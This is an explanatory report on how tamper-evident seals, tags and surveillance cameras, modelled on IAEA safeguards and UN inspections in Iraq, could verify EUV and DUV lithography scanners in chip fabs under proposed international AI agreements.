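# Tamper-evident seals and surveillance cameras on chipmaking equipment

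## What would seals and cameras in a chip fab be meant to show?

Inspectors leave tamper-evident seals and surveillance cameras in buildings they do not control. A seal, such as a wire loop through a hasp, shows whether someone has opened it but does not stop them from doing so. A camera records what happens in front of it between inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses both to check that states do not divert nuclear material from civil plants to weapons. Researchers in AI governance have proposed international agreements to limit the development of AI, and some of their proposals include checks on the factories that make AI chips. An agreement might use seals and cameras on the machines in those factories as one way to carry out these checks.

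In such an arrangement, the host is the inspected state together with the company that runs the factory. The inspectorate is the body that checks compliance, which may be an international agency or a team from another party to the agreement. Besides seals and cameras, the inspectorate would use tags. A tag identifies a single object by a mark or a measured surface feature that is hard to copy or move to another object. All these devices help maintain what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that what they verified earlier has not changed. If a team identifies twelve machines in March and returns in September, it can rely on the March findings only if the record is unbroken. Otherwise, it has to repeat the work.

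### Fabs and scanners

A fab, or fabrication plant, makes chips by building up circuits in layers on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. For each layer, one machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, a scanner projects the layer's pattern onto the film, and other machines etch the pattern into the material underneath or deposit new material. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times. The work takes place in a cleanroom because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. Pumps, power supplies and lasers are on a lower level, called the sub-fab. The pattern is on a mask, a plate that the operator loads into the scanner and can swap for another, so one scanner can print layers of a phone processor in the morning and of an AI chip in the afternoon.

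Advanced fabs use two kinds of scanner. The most capable deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5-nanometer light, which prints much finer patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV scanners. They currently have no alternative for making chips of the five-nanometer generation and below, which includes the most advanced AI chips, as Gilli, Gilli and colleagues explain in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (2026). The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has made seven-nanometer chips with DUV scanners by printing several patterns on the same wafer, one after another. This method costs more, spoils more chips and becomes less competitive with each generation.

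An EUV scanner is about the size of a school bus and weighs 180 tons (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, Reuters, June 2026). It has some 100,000 components and travels in pieces on several aircraft (Shilov, *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*, 2026). There are few scanners to keep track of. ASML says it has produced 340, of which 26 are out of service, leaving 314 (*Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*, The Economist, July 2026).

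Millions of AI chips already exist. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), there appears to be no central register of them, but fewer than 20 plants make new cutting-edge ones. Most AI chips are made with versions of a single five-nanometer process at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and probably only two or three plants can run it, according to the notes to a draft treaty on the companion website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

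### Why an agreement might reach installed machines

Export controls, the main tool governments now use, apply to sales and transfers. Once a scanner is installed in a fab, its export licence gives no continuing evidence of where it is or what it does, yet the machine may keep producing for many years. The notes on If Anyone Builds It give this long life as the reason for treating equipment more strictly than chips. AI chips last only a few years, but a country that joined the treaty, built up a chip industry and then withdrew would still be able to make more.

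Fabs also matter for checks that happen elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart describe a check in which a data center shows that it has too few unexplained chip-hours for a forbidden training run. This works only if the inspectorate knows how many chips exist, so a secret production line would undermine it. They think that tracking chips from the fab onward, along with critical inputs such as EUV scanners, could probably prevent covert production for years. A seal good enough to deter theft by a truck driver would offer little protection against the opponents they assume, which are states that might spend billions of dollars to get around the checks.

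For data centers, Scher and Thiergart describe a register of chips and their owners, inspections of a random sample, perimeter controls, cameras trained on the chips, and tamper-evident seals or packaging on the chips themselves. They warn that the seals and packaging help detect violations but do not prevent them. For the supply chain, they call for registration of key production sites, physical inspections and continuous monitoring of fabs, and shared export controls on production equipment. The export controls would reduce the number of countries that have to take part.

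*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a fuller scheme. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favors halting the development of AI more capable than humans. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above a set amount of computation and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored facilities. The coalition would track newly made chips so that all of them stayed within the scheme, and inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to chips in use.

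On production, the notes on If Anyone Builds It suggest starting with the processor, the high-bandwidth memory beside it, and the later steps of packaging, testing and server assembly, "along with key inputs such as EUV lithography machines." The notes don't mention seals or cameras. They also consider a stricter alternative, a ban on all new AI chips, under which inspectors would still have to visit fabs to confirm that these made only other kinds of chip or had shut down. What seals and cameras would have to show therefore depends on the agreement, because lithography scanners would keep running under the main draft but some might have to stop under a ban.

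### The dispute of June 2026

A dispute between the US government and ASML shows how hard it is to establish where a scanner is when no neutral party keeps the record. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's senior executives of a concern that an EUV machine might be operating in China, where export controls have kept them out since 2019. ASML replied that it "has never shipped an EUV machine to China," nor any part specially designed for one.

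*ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports the company's argument that nobody could easily move, let alone run, a machine of that size without its knowledge, because the scanners are few and need constant servicing. The rest of ASML's case came from its own records. According to The Economist, it told American officials that it knew the exact location of all 340 machines, monitored them online and was the only company that could transport them. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that every EUV machine it had shipped was either at a customer's site or back with the company, the Korean outlet Digital Today reported.

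The American side offered less. The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof. Unnamed senior officials said there were indications that ASML was not acting in good faith and pointed to exports of EUV-related equipment, which the company denies. They would not share evidence, citing its sensitivity. People briefed on the allegation told The Economist it was "unverified" but "not unfounded." The Dutch trade minister said on July 2 that the government was not investigating. Gilli and colleagues noted that there was still no public evidence for the claim at the end of July.

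The public evidence strongly supports ASML's claim that no complete machine reached China, and many industry experts also thought it highly unlikely that one had. But the inventory is ASML's own, the company has a lot of money at stake, and an outsider could not have checked the inventory without visiting every site. If an inspectorate had tagged the machines beforehand, it could have checked for them at their declared locations. A full count would have answered the question about ASML's scanners without requiring either government to disclose intelligence or rely on the manufacturer's word.

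Such evidence would not have settled the whole dispute, which involved several questions. Some of the experts who doubted that a whole scanner had moved thought that components might have, perhaps through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. Others suspected that the real worry was the older DUV equipment, most of which ASML may legally sell to China. A stolen component may help someone design a scanner years from now, whereas a diverted scanner might print chips much sooner if its new owners could keep it running. Gilli and colleagues argue that access to a scanner or its subsystems could speed up a rival's learning about individual components, but would not provide the experience, supplier relationships and maintenance skills needed to build and run such machines competitively.

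Another weakness of relying on the manufacturer is that ASML's detailed knowledge of its machines comes from servicing them. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would restrict servicing, spare parts and software support for the hundreds of DUV scanners already in China. If ASML's engineers stopped visiting those fabs, its knowledge of the equipment there would presumably become outdated, and the company could tell an inspectorate less.

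### Five claims

"The scanners are where they should be, doing what they should" is too loose a statement for any device to support. It breaks down into at least five claims:

1. This is the machine that the host declared.
2. The machine has not left.
3. The machine is idle.
4. Nobody has altered the machine.
5. The monitoring device itself is intact.

A tag would be used to identify a scanner. A serial-number plate would not be enough, because a workshop can unscrew it and fix it to something else, or make another. Deciding what to tag is difficult because engineers remove and replace many of a scanner's parts as whole units, or modules, such as the light source or the stage that carries the wafer. A tag on the frame identifies only the frame and doesn't show whether the valuable parts inside are still the original ones. Tagging the modules as well would show this, but the record would then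 need a new entry whenever a module went out for repair. On the first visit, a tag establishes only that a particular object was there on that day. To connect it with a particular scanner on the production list, the inspectorate needs the maker's records.

For a complete EUV scanner, the easiest of the five things to check is whether the machine has left. An inspector can confirm that it is there during a visit by finding the tagged frame in its place. Between visits, the inspectorate could point a camera at the machine and the route out of the building, or run a seal from the frame to the floor. Even without a camera or seal, a host would struggle to remove 180 tons of equipment, set it up elsewhere, use it and return it between visits if inspectors came every few months. Removal of modules is harder to check because they legitimately leave fabs in crates, and a camera that records a crate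 going through a door does not show what is inside.

A seal could be most useful for showing that a machine is idle. A scanner that receives no wafers prints no chips, so the inspectorate could seal the opening where wafers enter, or a power or light connection that the machine needs to work. If the seal is intact and there is no other way around it, the scanner has not been in production. A broken seal is much less informative, since it doesn't show whether one wafer went through or ten thousand. A camera on the wafer entrance could help, but only if its record is nearly complete. Modern scanners can expose more than a hundred wafers an hour, so a one-hour gap could hide a lot of work on a single layer, though finishing a chip takes many more passes. Idle scanners are of limited interest to an agreement that lets chipmaking continue, such as the main draft on If Anyone Builds It, so seals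 would suit a production ban or a fab that its owner has mothballed far better.

Seals could also support the claim that nobody has altered the machine, if they were placed on the panels and joints that someone would have to open to reach the parts inside. An inspectorate might worry that the host could lend out a module for copying, fit a part that raises output, or reset a counter that logs exposures. Intact seals on every opening are good evidence against the first two, but no evidence against a change made through software, which may not require opening the machine. Once an engineer has opened a panel for a legitimate repair, the seal can confirm only that the panel was open. A camera might then show who was there and which large parts went in and out, but little of what anyone did inside the housing. How reliable the claim is in practice therefore depends on how often engineers need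 to open the machine.

All of this assumes that the monitoring device is intact. The host controls the building, the power and the network, and it has months alone with the equipment. It could replace a seal with a good copy or feed a camera old footage of a quiet room. The inspectorate can put the camera in a sealed housing that reveals entry, but then it has to trust that seal. Ultimately, it has to rely on something inspectors examine themselves, such as a seal they compare with their own earlier record of it.

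### What neither device can establish

Seals and cameras on declared scanners give no information about undeclared ones. This problem is small today for EUV scanners, because one company makes them all and says it knows where they are, but it is growing for DUV scanners. Sterling reports in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* (Reuters, July 2026) that China plans to make five immersion scanners, the more advanced kind of DUV machine, in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the 131 that ASML shipped in 2025. The Chinese scanners would not appear in an inventory drawn from ASML's records, so an inspectorate would also need the Chinese makers' production records and some independent reason to trust them.

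Chinese EUV scanners are further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in Shenzhen, but that it had not yet made a working chip and the government wanted it to do so by 2028. In October 2026 a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype EUV light source and promised a commercial product within three to five years. Its reported performance falls far short of what chipmakers need, and experts doubt that China can build a viable EUV scanner within a decade (Jo 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). These forecasts are uncertain. Scher and Thiergart single out the possibility that highly capable AI could open other routes to making chips, and The Economist reported that experts conceded the Chinese project was moving faster than they had expected.

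Seals and cameras also cannot establish what chips a working scanner prints. In an automated fab, wafers enter and leave the scanner in closed containers, and a camera outside the machine records much the same scene whichever mask is in use. The host can also change the product without disturbing a seal on the housing. Inspectors could learn more from the masks or the scanner's job records, but examining them is a different kind of inspection, and they are among the things a chipmaker most wants to keep secret. Finished chips are easier to judge. The notes on If Anyone Builds It point out that current AI chips can be distinguished from phone chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. An inspector could look for these features at the packaging and testing stages, after the wafer has left the last scanner.

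## How do the IAEA's seals and cameras work, and how reliable are they?

In 2025 the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, according to agency figures in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The number of cameras has hardly changed since 2016, when the IAEA put it at over 1,400. The number of seals verified varies more, and was 27,900 in 2021. By mid-2025 the agency's equipment register, which also includes computers and laboratory instruments, held about 55,600 items that had cost more than €259 million, according to *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the IAEA's annual report on safeguards, its term for these checks.

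Seals and cameras supplement the IAEA's main evidence, which is accountancy. Inspectors measure nuclear material and compare the results with the host's books, and the devices help them detect undeclared movement of it, according to the agency's 2011 technical manual, *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*. If a seal on a drum of uranium breaks, inspectors can measure the contents again. At a fab, inspectors could recount the scanners after a gap in the record, but not the wafers that had gone through them.

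A sealing system consists of a container, the wire or cable that holds it shut, and the seal that joins the ends of the wire. Inspectors have to examine all three, because an intact seal doesn't show that the contents are untouched if someone could have reached them through a hole in the container. This matters for scanners because their makers designed the housings to keep out dust and give engineers access, without considering inspection.

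### Seals without power

Since the 1960s, the IAEA has used a metal cap seal, or E-CAP, a copper and brass device about the size of a coin. Heidi Smartt of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, described the routine to Nuclear Engineering International. Before a seal leaves Vienna, staff scratch the inside and melt solder onto it to create a random pattern, then photograph it. At the plant, an inspector loops a stranded wire around the item, threads it through the seal and snaps the cap onto the base. Months or years later, an inspector checks the wire and the container for damage, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to Vienna. Staff there open it, compare the pattern with the photograph, and look and feel for signs of tampering. Smartt called this examination "relatively subjective."

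The materials for a metal seal cost perhaps a dollar, but examining the returned seals takes about two staff members. Wagman's *Small device, big effect* reports that the agency verified over 17,000 passive seals in 2021. If nearly all of these were metal seals, each examiner checked 35 to 40 per working day. Even if each examiner cost the agency $150,000 a year, the labor would add less than $20 to the cost of each seal.

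The delay is a bigger drawback than the cost. An inspector who cuts the wire does not have the final result until the seal reaches Vienna, and by then the plant may have opened the container or moved it. Each check also destroys the seal, so the inspector has to fit a new one. In 2011 the agency planned to speed up the checks with a laser that would read the metal's surface and an electrical probe that would test the wire.

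The IAEA later adopted a new design, the Field Verifiable Passive Seal. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) describes how IAEA engineers sought to use newer materials and technology to improve on a seal that had been in service for more than 50 years. The new seal has aluminum and polycarbonate parts with unique patterns etched into their surfaces, and it needs no tools, batteries or maintenance. When fitting one, the inspector places a special lens and light over it, takes three reference photographs and enters the seal's location. The software sends the photographs and location to Vienna. On a later visit, an inspector takes new photographs with the same equipment and compares them with the originals on the spot. The seal reader also logs who attached and checked the seal, and when, which staff used to record by hand.

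The agency planned to expand use of the new seal from 2023, and in mid-2025 it was still replacing the metal seals. In a fab, an inspector could check the new seal in front of the engineers waiting to open the machine, and if they disagreed about its condition, both sides could still examine it.

Inspectors can also check the COBRA seal on site. It costs about $100 and uses a cable of many plastic optical fibers instead of a metal wire. When the inspector closes the seal, the ends of the fibers form a random pattern inside it. Light shone into the loop makes the pattern visible, and a camera in the reader takes a magnified image right after installation. The inspector takes another image at the next visit and compares the two. The body of the seal also contains reflective metal particles, which settled at random when the maker molded the plastic, so someone trying to pass off a copy would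 have to reproduce both patterns.

None of these seals records time. If inspectors find one open in September, they cannot tell from it whether someone opened it in April or August, or how often. Sandia has built a prototype that partly solves this problem without electronics. It contains L-DOPA, a chemical that turns dark brown on contact with oxygen, so damage starts to show within an hour and is obvious within a day. A surveillance camera in the room could record the change and so give an approximate date. The IAEA has not adopted the device, though Sandia based its work on the agency's published requirements for passive seals.

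For temporary jobs, the IAEA has an adhesive seal made of commercial tape that deforms visibly if someone peels it off and sticks it back. It intends the seal for 24 hours or less. An inspector present for a repair could use it on a panel overnight, but would need a longer-lasting seal to cover the time until the next visit.

### Electronic seals

The Electronic Optical Sealing System, or EOSS, sends a pulse of light around a loop of optical fiber about eight times a second. If a pulse doesn't return, the loop is open, and the seal records the date, the time and how long the opening lasts. To bypass the loop, an intruder would have to cut the fiber and splice in a substitute between two pulses. The fiber is nine micrometers across, roughly a tenth of the width of a human hair, and the IAEA knew of no way to splice it that quickly when it published its manual. The seal also erases its cryptographic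 keys if someone breaks into its housing.

A seal's loop can be more than a kilometer long, so one seal could in principle secure a row of panels, but opening any panel would then break the loop for all of them. Up to 32 seals can share a readout connection. Two lithium AA batteries power a seal for two years, and permanent installations can use external power. Inspectors can reuse the seal, read it remotely, and link it to cameras that take a picture when the seal is opened.

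When an engineer cuts a metal seal's wire to make a legitimate repair, the record ends. An EOSS on the same panel would keep recording. It might show that the panel opened at 2:10 a.m. and closed at 5:40 a.m., and inspectors could check those times against the fab's maintenance log. They would not know what the engineer did in between, but they would know that the panel was shut for the rest of the month. The IAEA also lets the host's own staff attach an EOSS, provided that an inspector verifies it before anyone detaches it.

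Electronic seals cost up to a few thousand dollars each, which would be a minor expense for scanners. If an inspectorate put 20 seals, at $3,000 apiece, on each of the 314 EUV scanners that ASML counts as in service, it would need 6,280 seals and pay about $19 million. The IAEA verifies about four times that many seals in a year. Staff time would matter more, and it would depend on how often someone had to check or explain an opening.

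The IAEA is replacing the EOSS with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal. By mid-2025 it had deployed the new seal at eight facilities in four states, and in 2024 it completed the design of a wireless version. In October 2024 it asked companies to bid for production work in *Testing and assembly of Active Universal Asymmetric Seal (AUAS)* (2024). The new seal therefore has a much shorter record in the field than the EOSS.

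### Lasers for surfaces and spaces

A seal protects only the opening it closes. Someone could cut through the wall of a container, take what was inside and weld the hole shut. The IAEA checks for this with laser mapping, which scans part of the container's surface and builds a three-dimensional image of its cracks, pits, dents and corrosion. Inspectors compare the image with an earlier scan, and a cut and a new weld would change it. Inspectors used the system on casks of spent fuel in Canada in 2024, and the agency has also tested it at a storage facility in Romania.

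A related instrument identifies cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process, by surface irregularities that differ from one cylinder to the next. An inspector uses a portable laser unit to record these irregularities for the cylinders that a plant intends to use in the coming months. A fixed unit then recognizes each cylinder as it moves between areas of the plant, with no inspector present. An inspectorate would want something close to this for scanner modules, which also travel in and out for legitimate reasons. It would first have to find out whether a module's surface stays recognizable after cleaning and repair.

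The IAEA's laser curtain detects anything that enters a defined area, such as the part of a storage facility that holds spent fuel casks. One curtain can replace the seals on individual casks. At the end of 2024 the IAEA had curtains at five facilities in four states, and it had finished testing one at a storage facility in Germany. Laser curtains suit places that people rarely need to enter. Around a working scanner, a curtain would detect engineers and wafer deliveries all day. Around a mothballed scanner or in a locked room of spare modules, almost any entry would be worth investigating.

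### Cameras and the review of images

The IAEA's current camera is the DCM-C5, part of its Next Generation Surveillance System. The agency developed its own system because it needed cameras that could run securely and unattended for long periods, and repeated searches had found no commercial camera that would do this without costly changes. It planned to replace its older cameras between 2012 and about 2020, but the work was still not quite complete in mid-2025. An inspectorate for chip fabs could probably move faster by borrowing the IAEA's designs, but the delay suggests that suitable equipment might not be ready when an agreement is signed.

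A camera can take up to one picture per second, cover more than 180 degrees with a fisheye lens and record four fields of view at once. It stores images locally and, where the host allows it, sends them to Vienna or a regional office. Batteries keep it running if the power fails. The agency's data center also collects data on the condition of connected equipment every night, so technicians can often deal with a failing camera before it stops. In 2011 these connections cost about as much per month as a household internet line.

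Inspectors set the interval between pictures so that at least two would show an item being moved, because a single picture does not show which way the item is moving. The interval can therefore be at most half as long as the quickest removal. If engineers needed an hour to take a large module past the camera, a picture every 30 minutes would be enough. A wafer container in view for 30 seconds would need one every 15 seconds, or 5,760 pictures a day. At the camera's fastest rate of one per second, it would take 86,400 pictures a day.

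According to the IAEA, optical surveillance is most effective in storage areas, such as spent fuel ponds, where few activities could be mistaken for the removal of nuclear material. Two or more cameras typically cover the whole area. When little else is moving in a pond hall, an inspector can quickly find a moving crane among thousands of nearly identical pictures. On a production floor, people and equipment move in most pictures, and the inspector has to decide which movements were part of normal work.

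Software has long done some of the sorting of pictures. The program that inspectors used in 2011 could pick out those in which the scene had changed. This works well in a pond hall but would select a large share of the pictures from a busy fab. The agency has since developed deep-learning software that detects particular objects. Such software can be trained on example images to recognize a fuel cask, for instance, and ignore a cleaner with a trolley.

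By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorized deep-learning review at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The agency says this saves inspectors substantial time but gives no figure. With support from the European Commission, it is also adding a tool to its review software for training new models. Approving each facility separately makes sense because a model that performs well in one building may fail in another with different lighting and equipment. A fab would need its own training images, and the host would have to agree to their use. Even then, the software could not identify which chips a scanner was printing.

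### What 99.9 percent availability means

The IAEA reports that its digital cameras, electronic seals and radiation-measuring systems exceeded 99.9 percent availability in the year to June 2025. It defines the figure as follows:

availability = 1 − (system failures ÷ total system uses)

A reliability of 99.9 percent means one failure in every thousand uses. This is good evidence that powered devices can work for long periods without an inspector present. They had to in Ukraine, where the war limited inspectors' access to nuclear plants and the IAEA relied on remote data and installed equipment to maintain continuity of knowledge.

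The availability figure does not measure the false-alarm rate, because a false alarm can come from a device that works perfectly. If a technician opens a sealed panel at night to stop a coolant leak, an electronic seal correctly records the opening. The inspectorate then has an alarm with an innocent cause, but availability stays the same because the system has not failed. Availability also stays the same if a camera takes every picture on time while a parked crate blocks its view. The figure excludes passive seals, so it would not reflect a seal wire that a forklift had snagged.

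The unit is also wrong for planning, because an inspectorate would need to know how many unexplained events to expect per scanner per month, and the IAEA does not specify how long a "use" lasts. The agency attributes the high figure partly to redundancy. If one of two cameras fails and the other keeps recording, the system presumably still counts as available, so individual parts may fail more often than once in a thousand uses.

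Availability also does not measure how often a host could defeat a device without leaving a trace. A seal that someone had copied perfectly would count as a success. To address this danger, the IAEA has an independent body look for weaknesses in every type of seal the agency authorizes. These assessments can uncover ways to attack a seal, but they cannot establish how likely a state with years to prepare is to find another.

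### Why inspectors use two devices together

Where nuclear material is hard to reach, the IAEA often covers each plausible route for removing it with two independent devices, such as two types of seal, a seal and a camera, or two surveillance systems that use different techniques. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2024) records that the agency approved such dual arrangements for stores in Mexico and Slovenia. A year later, the agency approved one for a dry storage facility in Brazil.

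The benefit of a second device depends on it sharing no weakness with the first. Suppose that each device has a 1 percent chance of losing its record in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both records that year is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If one power cut can disable both devices, the chance could be close to 1 percent, and the second device would then add almost nothing. Similarly, a host that had found a way to defeat one EOSS could use it on a second EOSS, but would need a different method for a camera.

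An inspectorate could seal a scanner's wafer entrance and point a battery-powered camera at it. If the seal broke by accident, the pictures might show that no wafers had entered, and if the camera failed, an intact seal would indicate that the entrance had stayed closed. Two cameras on the fab's own power supply and network would be a much weaker pair. The inspectorate would also need a rule for when the devices disagreed. If it investigated whenever either one gave a warning, it would catch more violations but also have more false alarms to resolve.

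### Equipment that opens on a schedule

Seals are very well suited to some nuclear plant equipment, such as the vessels of light-water reactors, which stay closed for long periods and open only briefly, at expected times. Most power reactors are of this type, and they usually shut down for refueling every one to two years. In between, the fuel stays inside the closed vessel. Inspectors can seal the closure, return when the operator has announced a shutdown, and check the seal before work begins. Refueling can take weeks, so the IAEA records it with cameras and radiation detectors instead of keeping inspectors there throughout. Inspectors can apply a new seal when the vessel is closed again.

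Even then, a camera records only part of what inspectors need to know. The IAEA acknowledged in 1977 that a film of refueling showed the machinery moving but not exactly how many fuel elements it moved. That number had to come from other checks. Pictures of engineers at an open scanner would have the same limitation.

CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, are a closer parallel to a working scanner because operators refuel them while they run. An inspector cannot seal a reactor shut if fuel regularly passes in and out, so the IAEA puts radiation detectors along the spent fuel's route. These count the bundles and record their direction, and another detector checks that no spent fuel leaves through ports outside the normal route. Wafers emit no radiation that would let a detector outside the scanner count them, so an inspectorate would have to count the wafer containers or use data from the scanner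 itself.

Frequent openings also make it harder for inspectors to handle every seal. Sweden plans to bury its spent fuel deep underground, and transport casks would have to be sealed, checked on arrival and unsealed about once a day for several decades. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017), a Sandia publication, concludes that sending IAEA inspectors to do all of this would place a heavy burden on the agency, and considers seals that the operator's staff could handle. A fab that runs around the clock would probably need a similar arrangement, since its owner would not leave a broken scanner idle until an inspector arrived.

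## What happened when inspectors monitored working production machines in Iraq and Iran?

A scanner in a busy fab runs day and night, so it can't stay sealed for a year or more as a reactor vessel can. The closest precedents for monitoring such machines come from Iraq and Iran. In the 1990s, United Nations inspectors monitored Iraqi factories that could have made parts for banned weapons. From 2016, the IAEA monitored Iranian workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Both countries eventually stopped cooperating, so the two cases also show how much inspectors can still learn when that happens.

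### How the Iraqi system worked

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council prohibited Iraq from having chemical weapons, biological weapons or ballistic missiles with a range over 150 kilometers. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to eliminate these weapons and check that Iraq did not make more, and it gave the nuclear work to the IAEA. Iraq could still make shorter-range missiles, vaccines and industrial chemicals. Much of the equipment for these products was dual-use, meaning it could also make banned weapons, just as a scanner can print both permitted and forbidden chips.

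After Iraq accepted long-term monitoring in late 1993, UNSCOM carried out baseline inspections to decide what monitoring each site needed. In early 1994, its missile teams visited 33 facilities, followed the production process at each one, and worked out which machines to tag and where to put cameras. These details come from an UNSCOM report circulated with the *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (Türk and van Walsum, 1999).

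By the time of that report, UNSCOM had tagged 38 pieces of dual-use equipment in the missile industry and installed 74 cameras at 15 missile facilities. It had put another 30 cameras at seven suspected chemical and biological weapons sites, with sensors to detect tampering, according to Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000). UNSCOM and the IAEA shared the cameras on several machines that could have served both missile and nuclear programs.

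Most of the missile cameras covered what UNSCOM called check points. These included the machines that formed metal tubes, mixed solid propellant and balanced gyroscopes, as well as the stands where Iraq tested engines. Inspectors used the images to estimate the number, quality and intended use of the components a factory was making. Cameras were particularly useful at the test stands because they could record the tests Iraq had declared and reveal any it had not. In a fab, a camera could similarly be used to count wafers as they enter a scanner.

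The monitoring equipment was sometimes simple. The Christian Science Monitor's *How UN 'Inspects' An Iraq Site* describes a visit in February 1998 to a heavy-engineering factory near Baghdad, where workers were making oil-storage tanks under three UN cameras that sent images to the UN's Baghdad office by microwave. A thin plastic seal protected the door of the cameras' control box, and black tape held the electric plug in its socket. At a disused vaccine laboratory, inspectors had put numbered stickers on two machines so they could trace them if anyone moved them. Iraqi staff there said technicians came about once a month to check the camera seals and change the tapes. A broken seal might therefore have gone unexamined for weeks, though the Baghdad office could notice much sooner if the pictures stopped.

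Iraq had to declare all the equipment at its key missile facilities and report when it moved any. Inspectors checked these declarations against the tags and their own inventories. UNSCOM wanted above all to prevent Iraq from moving declared machines to undeclared sites. Twice a year, Iraq submitted about 1,000 pages of missile declarations, in addition to its notices of tests and equipment moves.

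Even with the cameras, a resident missile team of five to seven technical inspectors carried out about 350 inspections a year, most of them without notice. UNSCOM regarded these teams as the center of the system and expected to need more than twice as many people. *Lessons from UNSCOM and IAEA regarding remote monitoring and air sampling* (1996), a Sandia publication, concludes that remote monitoring could not substitute for trained inspectors on site. The *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), published by UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM in 1999, reports that by 1998 the UN's monitoring center in Baghdad had up to 100 staff, including support and administration.

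### What the cameras missed

UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a chapter of the same compendium, lists what went wrong with the cameras. Bright sunlight blinded some cameras at certain times of day, and dust covered lenses. Power cuts left rooms dark at night, and intense heat prevented some sites from transmitting. A cleanroom has steady light, filtered air and a reliable power supply, so a fab would avoid most of these faults.

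Other problems would carry over to a fab. Reviewing the images took considerable time and staff, even though there were fewer than a tenth as many cameras as the IAEA now maintains worldwide. Inspectors had also positioned some cameras poorly. They found the cameras more useful at missile sites than at biological ones, probably in part because an engine test is easy to recognize, while a fermenter looks much the same from outside whether it is growing a vaccine or a weapon. A scanner also looks much the same from outside whatever chips it is making.

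The most telling problem was that Iraq often avoided using a machine once a camera was pointing at it. The camera correctly recorded an idle machine, but inspectors could not tell where the work had gone. Iraq could do this because it had other equipment, and UNSCOM acknowledged that untagged machines with similar capabilities probably existed elsewhere in the country.

The owner of an EUV scanner would lose far more by avoiding a monitored machine, because EUV scanners are scarce and leaving one idle would sacrifice a large part of a fab's output. But a host with many DUV scanners could use the monitored ones for permitted chips and send forbidden work to any that inspectors had not found. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor every scanner of a given type, or at least know how many there were. Monitoring a sample would be enough only if the host could not tell which machines were in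 it.

Inspectors also had to look outside the declared sites. In 1995, Iraq began developing a plant to make ammonium perchlorate, an ingredient in missile propellant, without telling UNSCOM. Inspectors discovered a pilot plant in early 1996 when they visited a site not on their list.

Checks on imports were more effective. From 1996, both Iraq and its suppliers had to report sales of dual-use goods. Inspectors examined the goods at the border or a customs depot, checked them again after installation, and returned later to confirm they were still there. UNMOVIC called this mechanism critical to monitoring. The same approach would suit scanners from ASML, because inspectors could check a host's declarations against the company's delivery records. If a Chinese company sold scanners to a Chinese fab, the host government would have authority over both, so comparing their records would be a much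 weaker check.

Iraq also showed that an owner may be able to repair partly disabled equipment. Under UN supervision, it cut V-shaped pieces out of two casting chambers and a bowl for mixing missile propellant. Inspectors considered the equipment harmless, but Iraq later welded metal into the gaps to make it usable again. If an agreement required some scanners to stop, removing a module might disable them, but only while the host could not get a replacement.

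### Did the monitoring restrain Iraq?

UNMOVIC concluded that monitoring deterred Iraq from banned missile work. Iraq tried to hide some banned missile projects in 1992 and 1993 but halted them once the monitoring system was running. According to UNMOVIC, it resumed such work only between 1999 and 2002, when the inspectors were gone. Hussein Kamel, the former head of Iraq's military industries who defected in 1995, told inspectors that their system had been a deterrent, and other senior Iraqis agreed.

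The earlier report circulated by Türk and van Walsum is less favorable. Iraq imported banned gyroscopes in 1995, during the monitoring. Documents that emerged after the defection showed that Iraq had substantially misled UNSCOM for four years and had continued prohibited activities even under monitoring. UNMOVIC's claim is therefore too strong, but the difference between the two periods is good evidence that the system as a whole limited what Iraq did. The cameras' contribution can't be separated from the effects of surprise inspections, import checks, sanctions and the threat of force.

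### How Iraq ended it

The monitoring system in Iraq was vulnerable well before it collapsed. During a crisis in November 1997, Iraq blocked the view of some cameras and moved equipment, saying that it wanted to protect the machines from air strikes. This was plausible because the United States was threatening to bomb, but inspectors cannot tell from a missing machine and tag whether the owner feared bombs or had something to hide. They had to find the equipment again to restore their inventory, and they could not be sure what Iraq had done with it in the meantime. A fab might likewise remove valuable modules before a flood or a war, leaving the same gap in the record.

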